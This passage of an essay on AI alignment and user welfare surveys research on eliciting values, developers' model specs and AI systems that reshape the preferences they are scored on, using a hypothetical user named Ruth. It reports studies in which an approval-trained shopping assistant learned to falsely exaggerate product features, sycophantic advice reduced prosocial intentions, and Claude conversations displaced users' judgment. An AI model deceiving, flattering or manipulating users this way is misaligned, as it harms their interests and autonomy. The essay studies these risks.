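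That is less of a failure than it may seem, because the assistant can follow a role while people still disagree about what is good for Ruth. Doctors, for example, follow rules of consent that don't depend on any theory of welfare. Of all these targets, the role is the easiest to defend as a guide to conduct, because the assistant has to guess least about who Ruth really is.

### Richer models of what people value

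An assistant that gives priority to a person's values needs some way to recognize them. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that neither preferences nor plain text is enough for this. A ranking that puts a career above relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" is open to too many interpretations. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model could take helpfulness to mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

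One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which record how a person's values fit together and what justifies them. Such a model could represent that someone cares about her health in order to be there for her children. It would also exclude addictions and passing fads from what counts as a value.

Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people begin with a slogan or a verdict, but the interviewer asks what they would attend to when choosing. It treats these considerations as their values unless they are merely means to something else. One person who wanted the reply to cite the Bible turned out, on reflection, to care about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors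 with more life experience.

Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another in that situation would make someone wiser. The method combines these judgments into a graph to identify the values judged wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

Something similar could help Ruth's assistant. If it asked her what she pays attention to when she decides how to end a day, she might mention feeling looked after and being ready for tomorrow, but probably not the number of videos she has seen. Edelman and colleagues also discuss values that explain when each of two other values should come first. For example, respect for a listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. For Ruth, this value might be taking care of herself, which would favor sleep on most nights and videos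 after the worst days.

The method helps Sebo's worker much less. Her career and her family are both values by any sensible test, and she may have no third value for deciding how much of one to give up for the other. The judgments about wisdom are also a problem because they come from other people. If observers see a person's true self in whatever they approve of, they may well see wisdom there too. The 89% figure is good evidence that people accept the procedure as a fair way to decide how a shared chatbot should behave, but weak evidence that the winning value is good for a particular girl.

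Edelman and colleagues say these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also leave open how to tell whether an AI is helping a person think about her values or subtly steering her.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they want their assistants, Claude and ChatGPT, to treat users, and both say their models don't always live up to these accounts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to help by considering what a person wants right now, the goals behind her request, and the standards she takes for granted, not by naively following instructions or pleasing her. Claude should also respect her right to decide things within her own life and give weight to her long-term wellbeing. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it her way.

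Claude's constitution applies the test of reflective endorsement to people's reliance on Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." A user may want a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it, in which case her reliance passes the test. It might not if she had said that she wanted to become a better programmer. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

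Suppose Ruth asked Claude at midnight to keep her entertained. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, which favors what she says at noon. But it also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, which favors what she says at midnight. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude is supposed to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom. According to the constitution, people have learned to condemn both paternalism and encouraging unhealthy patterns, but in Ruth's case avoiding one risks the other. The constitution leaves the balance to Claude's judgment, and Anthropic admits that it finds it difficult to decide how much latitude to give users.

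OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives more weight to instructions. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Its "chain of command" ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's first, then developers', then users'. A few hard rules cannot be overridden by anyone, but users can change the defaults that rank below them. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently, since the company would then have to judge moral questions on a very broad scale.

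When the same person gives two conflicting instructions, the chain of command gives no priority to the one given in a calmer state. The 2025 text of the Spec let a later instruction replace an earlier one from the same source, so on its face the assistant would open Ruth's phone at half past eleven. The rule is clear, and nobody has to guess what she would endorse. But it also means she can't use the assistant to bind herself, which is what she wanted it for at noon.

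Yet OpenAI doesn't go by instructions alone. When it announced an earlier version of the Spec, it wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions, partly by working to understand their goals and giving critical feedback. It has also committed to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit her. To keep that promise, OpenAI needs a way to tell whether an hour benefits Ruth. It can't judge this by whether she stays for the hour, because the promise is meant to exclude time that people spend without benefiting.

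OpenAI argues that greater intelligence won't remove the need for written rules, since intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs between values a model should make. Ruth's case supports this. A more intelligent assistant would predict more accurately how she will feel in the morning, but it would still have to decide whether her preferences then count for more than her preferences the night before. It could at least ask her at noon what to do when she wants to be let in, and ask again the morning after each time it lets her in or refuses.

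## When the AI changes the preferences it serves

If the assistant asks Ruth every morning whether it did the right thing the night before, its developers can turn her answers into a score and train it to get more approval. It could do that by giving her evenings she is glad of, or by making her easier to please, until she approves of evenings she would now regret. The developers couldn't tell which had happened from the score.

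### A model in which the judge can change

Most methods of training an AI to serve a person assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much she wants it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a different reward function for each state of mind she could be in. A state of mind includes anything that affects how she rates outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the AI's actions can change the world, her state of mind, or both, and her new state of mind determines how she rates what happens next.

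The same person can therefore rate the same event differently in different states of mind. If one plan is rated best in every state of mind she could reach, the AI can follow it. If no plan is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which state of mind's ratings count before anyone can say which plan is best.

In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. It would then help her keep eating badly, and she would end up truly satisfied, even though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

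Carroll and colleagues count an AI as influencing someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Influence in this sense can be good, since changing people is much of the point of a tutor or a therapist.

### Ten months with the assistant

Suppose the assistant can leave Ruth's evenings as they are, or fill them with videos chosen so well that after a month she no longer minds losing sleep. She now gives her present life 6 points a month and a life of constant scrolling 2. After her preferences change, she would give them 3 and 9. The scrolling would start immediately, but her preferences would change only after the first month, so she would rate that month by her current preferences.

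| Who rates the ten months | Change Ruth | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is in each month | 2 + (9 × 9) = 83 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Ruth as she is now | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Ruth once changed | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

An assistant scored in real time, by how Ruth rates each month as she lives it, would change her. Scoring it by her rating at the end doesn't protect her either. If the assistant changed her, she would look back and rate what happened 90 and being left alone 30. If it left her alone, she would rate that 60 and being changed 20. She would approve of either outcome afterwards, as the man who joined the cult approved of joining. But an assistant trained to make her final rating as high as possible would change her, because 90 is higher than 60.

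Requiring both versions of Ruth to agree gives no verdict, because the present one prefers to be left alone and the changed one prefers the change.

The length of time also matters. Over two months, real-time scoring gives 11 for changing her and 12 for leaving her alone. Over three months, it gives 20 for changing her and 18 for leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a change can't be undone. If the person's average rating could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time scoring favors the change over a long enough period.

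Ruth might also care whether anyone changes her without her consent, which these sums leave out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly. If we took off 30 points for it in the first month, changing her would score 53 over ten months, and the assistant would leave her alone. Over thirteen months, though, changing her would score 80 and leaving her alone would score 78, so a fixed penalty prevents the change only over shorter periods.

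Scoring in real time resembles Bykvist's rule of counting how much a person likes a life while living it. That rule may be right about which of two lives would be better for Ruth, but rewarding an assistant by it is dangerous, because the assistant helps shape the preferences behind her ratings.

Yet the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome. Suppose the assistant keeps nudging Ruth to join a choir. She dreads the idea now, but after a month she would love it and find her old evenings dull. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story behind their own examples can make objectionable influence seem desirable, even though the mathematics stays the same. So the developers can't decide which changes to allow from the ratings alone.

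### Eight targets for the assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets that developers might set. The table applies them to Ruth and the videos, assuming she would stay as she is if the assistant did nothing.

| Target | Ratings that count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ruth's in each month | Changes her |
| Final | Ruth's at the end | Changes her |
| Initial | Ruth's at the start | Leaves her alone |
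| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Ruth's in each month, but only for plans that don't influence her preferences | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Ruth's in the current month only | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Ruth the designers trust | Depends on the designers |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Ruth's, and none may rate the plan below doing nothing | Leaves her alone |

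The two targets that change her are close to ones already in use. A recommender system that learns from clicks over a long period resembles the real-time target, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training on human feedback resembles the final target because people judge an answer after they have read it, so a model can do well by persuading or flattering them.

Five of the other targets protect Ruth here, but each has problems in other cases. The initial target protects her only because the developers measured her preferences before the change. If they had first measured them afterward, the assistant would keep her scrolling, and would draw her back to it if she ever began to want her sleep back.

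Relying on a person's initial ratings can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. By his initial ratings, an assistant should urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though as a poet he would rate every period of his life at minus 10. Using the preferences he would have had without the assistant doesn't avoid this problem, because he would have kept the ambition.

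The myopic target can favor clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later, and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores that later loss. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In Ruth's case, though, a longer horizon makes it worthwhile to change her.

The constrained target and unambiguous desirability are safer, but they often leave the AI with nothing to do. Unambiguous desirability would let the assistant move Ruth's videos to the bus ride home, provided that every version of her liked this at least as much as being left alone, but it would forbid the choir. It avoids a stalemate between the two Ruths only by making inaction the default, which favors the person she already is.

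Designers can avoid some of these problems if they give priority to one set of ratings, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and choose that set well. But they then have to decide for themselves which version of Ruth to trust.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept some risk of unwanted influence or make the AI so cautious that it does little good. Their examples are tiny and don't show how often real assistants face this choice. But the AI in them already knows every rating and how each one would change, so knowing more about Ruth wouldn't remove the choice.

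### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran presented a different approach, Constructive Alignment, in a workshop paper in January 2026. They accept that AI systems will change what people want, and they think that under unambiguous desirability an AI should usually do nothing. They would let an AI influence people within limits.

Their model includes all four layers of preference, from a person's passing wants to her broad values, and also tracks her beliefs. All of these can change as she uses the AI, because of what the AI does or how its designers present the options. The AI tries to improve its estimate of her well-being over a whole stretch of time, but may use only plans that satisfy certain constraints.

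One constraint is reflective endorsement. At a chosen end date, the person looks back over everything that has happened, and her dissatisfaction must be below a set level. She counts as dissatisfied if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. The plan to change Ruth passes if the end date is ten months away, because by then she prefers it, but fails if the date is the end of the first month, just before her preferences change. Kanwal and Tran recognize that the result depends on the date, and suggest that the constraint could instead require endorsement over a period. That wouldn't help much here, since Ruth would approve in nine of the ten months.

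A second constraint, inner coherence, limits how much the layers may conflict. Ruth's passing wants now conflict with her goal of getting enough sleep. The changed Ruth has no such conflict, so this constraint favors changing her. Kanwal and Tran probably wouldn't want that. In their example, someone earns money to support his family but works so much that he neglects them, and they suggest revising the goal to fit the deeper commitment. But their formula measures only how much the layers conflict, not which layer should change, so an assistant could satisfy it by weakening the commitment.

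The protection against manipulation therefore has to come mostly from the other constraints. One of these, bounded influence, limits how far a person's preferences may move from what they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention or, for a student, a human tutor. Ruth's rating of her old life falls by 3 points and her rating of the new one rises by 7, a total change of 10. A limit of 5 would rule out the videos, but it would also rule out the choir, because her ratings change by the same amount in both cases. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate for someone whose present course includes addiction or violence.

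Epistemic integrity forbids an AI from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate if her preferences depend on those beliefs. The assistant therefore couldn't tell Ruth that lost sleep is harmless, but it could still change her preferences just by finding funnier videos, as long as she still knew what the late nights were doing to her.

Finally, when the AI is unsure what a person wants, or her wants conflict, it should favor plans that keep her options open. This constraint seems the most useful in Ruth's case, since her wants conflict nearly every night. It is also the only one Kanwal and Tran describe without a formula.

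Constructive Alignment is a proposal that Kanwal and Tran haven't tested on people or an AI system. They leave open how to measure distance between preferences, which baseline to use, and how much change or regret to tolerate. Whoever makes these choices would decide whether Ruth's assistant could change her preferences.

### Keeping a person's ends open to revision

A person's wants are weaker evidence of her welfare if the system that satisfies them also helped to create them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, treats this as one reason to stop measuring value by preferences once AI can do most cognitive work. Ruan would instead measure something's value by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, and would require it to preserve their agency. By such a measure, it could matter whether Ruth can still reconsider how she spends her evenings,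 even if she is satisfied with them.

Requiring that Ruth stay able to revise her goals is attractive because it doesn't involve choosing between the two Ruths. It would allow the choir if she could easily leave, and it would count against videos that made her stop thinking about how she spends her evenings.

But offering her a way back isn't enough, because the changed Ruth would turn down her old evenings, much as Jayamma might turn down a promotion she had learned not to want. To be able to revise her ends, Ruth has to keep coming across reasons to want something else. She might need friends who still ask her to breakfast, or some evenings when the assistant suggests nothing. An assistant rewarded for her approval has no incentive to provide these, and might earn more approval without them.

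### Approval at the time and judgment afterwards

Researchers have begun to compare what people approve of immediately with what they think later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer during training. In one version, the customer rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. In the other, it first learned how the purchase would turn out.

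As the model trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell. The model had learned to exaggerate, for instance by falsely claiming that a product had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. They told each person what to look for, such as 8K resolution, and asked for a rating out of 5 before and after the person learned whether they had got it. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. More expensive suitable products scored between 0 and 1.

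| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating at the time | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward deception and that later approval can correct this. But the researchers had assigned the participants' aims, so only their information changed. The changed Ruth has all the information she needs about her ten months, and she still approves, so hindsight wouldn't correct her rating.

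Flattering advice may affect what people intend to do as well as what they believe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which sycophantic AI, meaning a system that tends to agree with the user, gave advice on conflicts with other people. Participants who got this advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. In two of the studies, they also trusted the system more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again than participants who used a less agreeable system.

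The agreeable system was significantly less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. That may be why people became less willing to make up, although this part of the analysis was exploratory. Training a system on those ratings would reinforce behavior that left people less inclined to apologize. A high rating can't show whether they will be glad of that later.

Engagement is another kind of immediate approval, and it can also conflict with what people say they want. In the study by Guo and colleagues, algorithmic recommendations were among the things people most regretted looking at, although a platform that counts views would treat them as a success. Kanwal and Tran cite an older experiment in which researchers arranged for a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, but they also became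 less polarized and reported greater well-being. Measured by engagement, their departure would have been only a loss. The experiment removed the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the way Facebook ranked posts.

### Real conversations with Claude

In the largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere analyzed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt the AI's value judgments in place of their own, or act against their values. Claude models rated the conversations, and in a check, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale.

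Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but that would still be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude wrote messages for people to send to a partner word for word, or told people their partner was toxic and they should leave.

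Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. This doesn't prove that people liked the risky parts, since they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. They may also have wanted someone else to decide for them, which isn't always bad.

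The pattern was different when a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average if users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying it hadn't sounded like them. But ratings were still above average if users had come to believe something false, and most of these users kept believing it.

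Training on approval wouldn't necessarily make all of this worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgment. They generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the one that scored highest with a preference model, a system trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Although this preference model was supposed to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, choosing by its scores didn't much change the share of answers that took over the person's judgment.

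In the sample from December, Sharma and colleagues found no cases of someone clearly taking on value judgments that weren't hers. They warn against concluding there were none. Their method depends on people recognizing the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone can lose track of her own values for years without noticing, as people sometimes do in relationships. If an assistant changed a person's values thoroughly enough, she would see nothing to complain about, and researchers using this method would count her as a satisfied user.

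To detect whether an AI assistant changes its users' preferences, researchers would have to ask people what they value, and which changes they would welcome, before they start using it. They could then follow these people for a year or more, alongside a similar group without an assistant. The comparison would show how much the assistant had changed people's preferences and whether they had wanted those changes. It couldn't settle every case, because some people would have changed in ways they had never thought to welcome or rule out.
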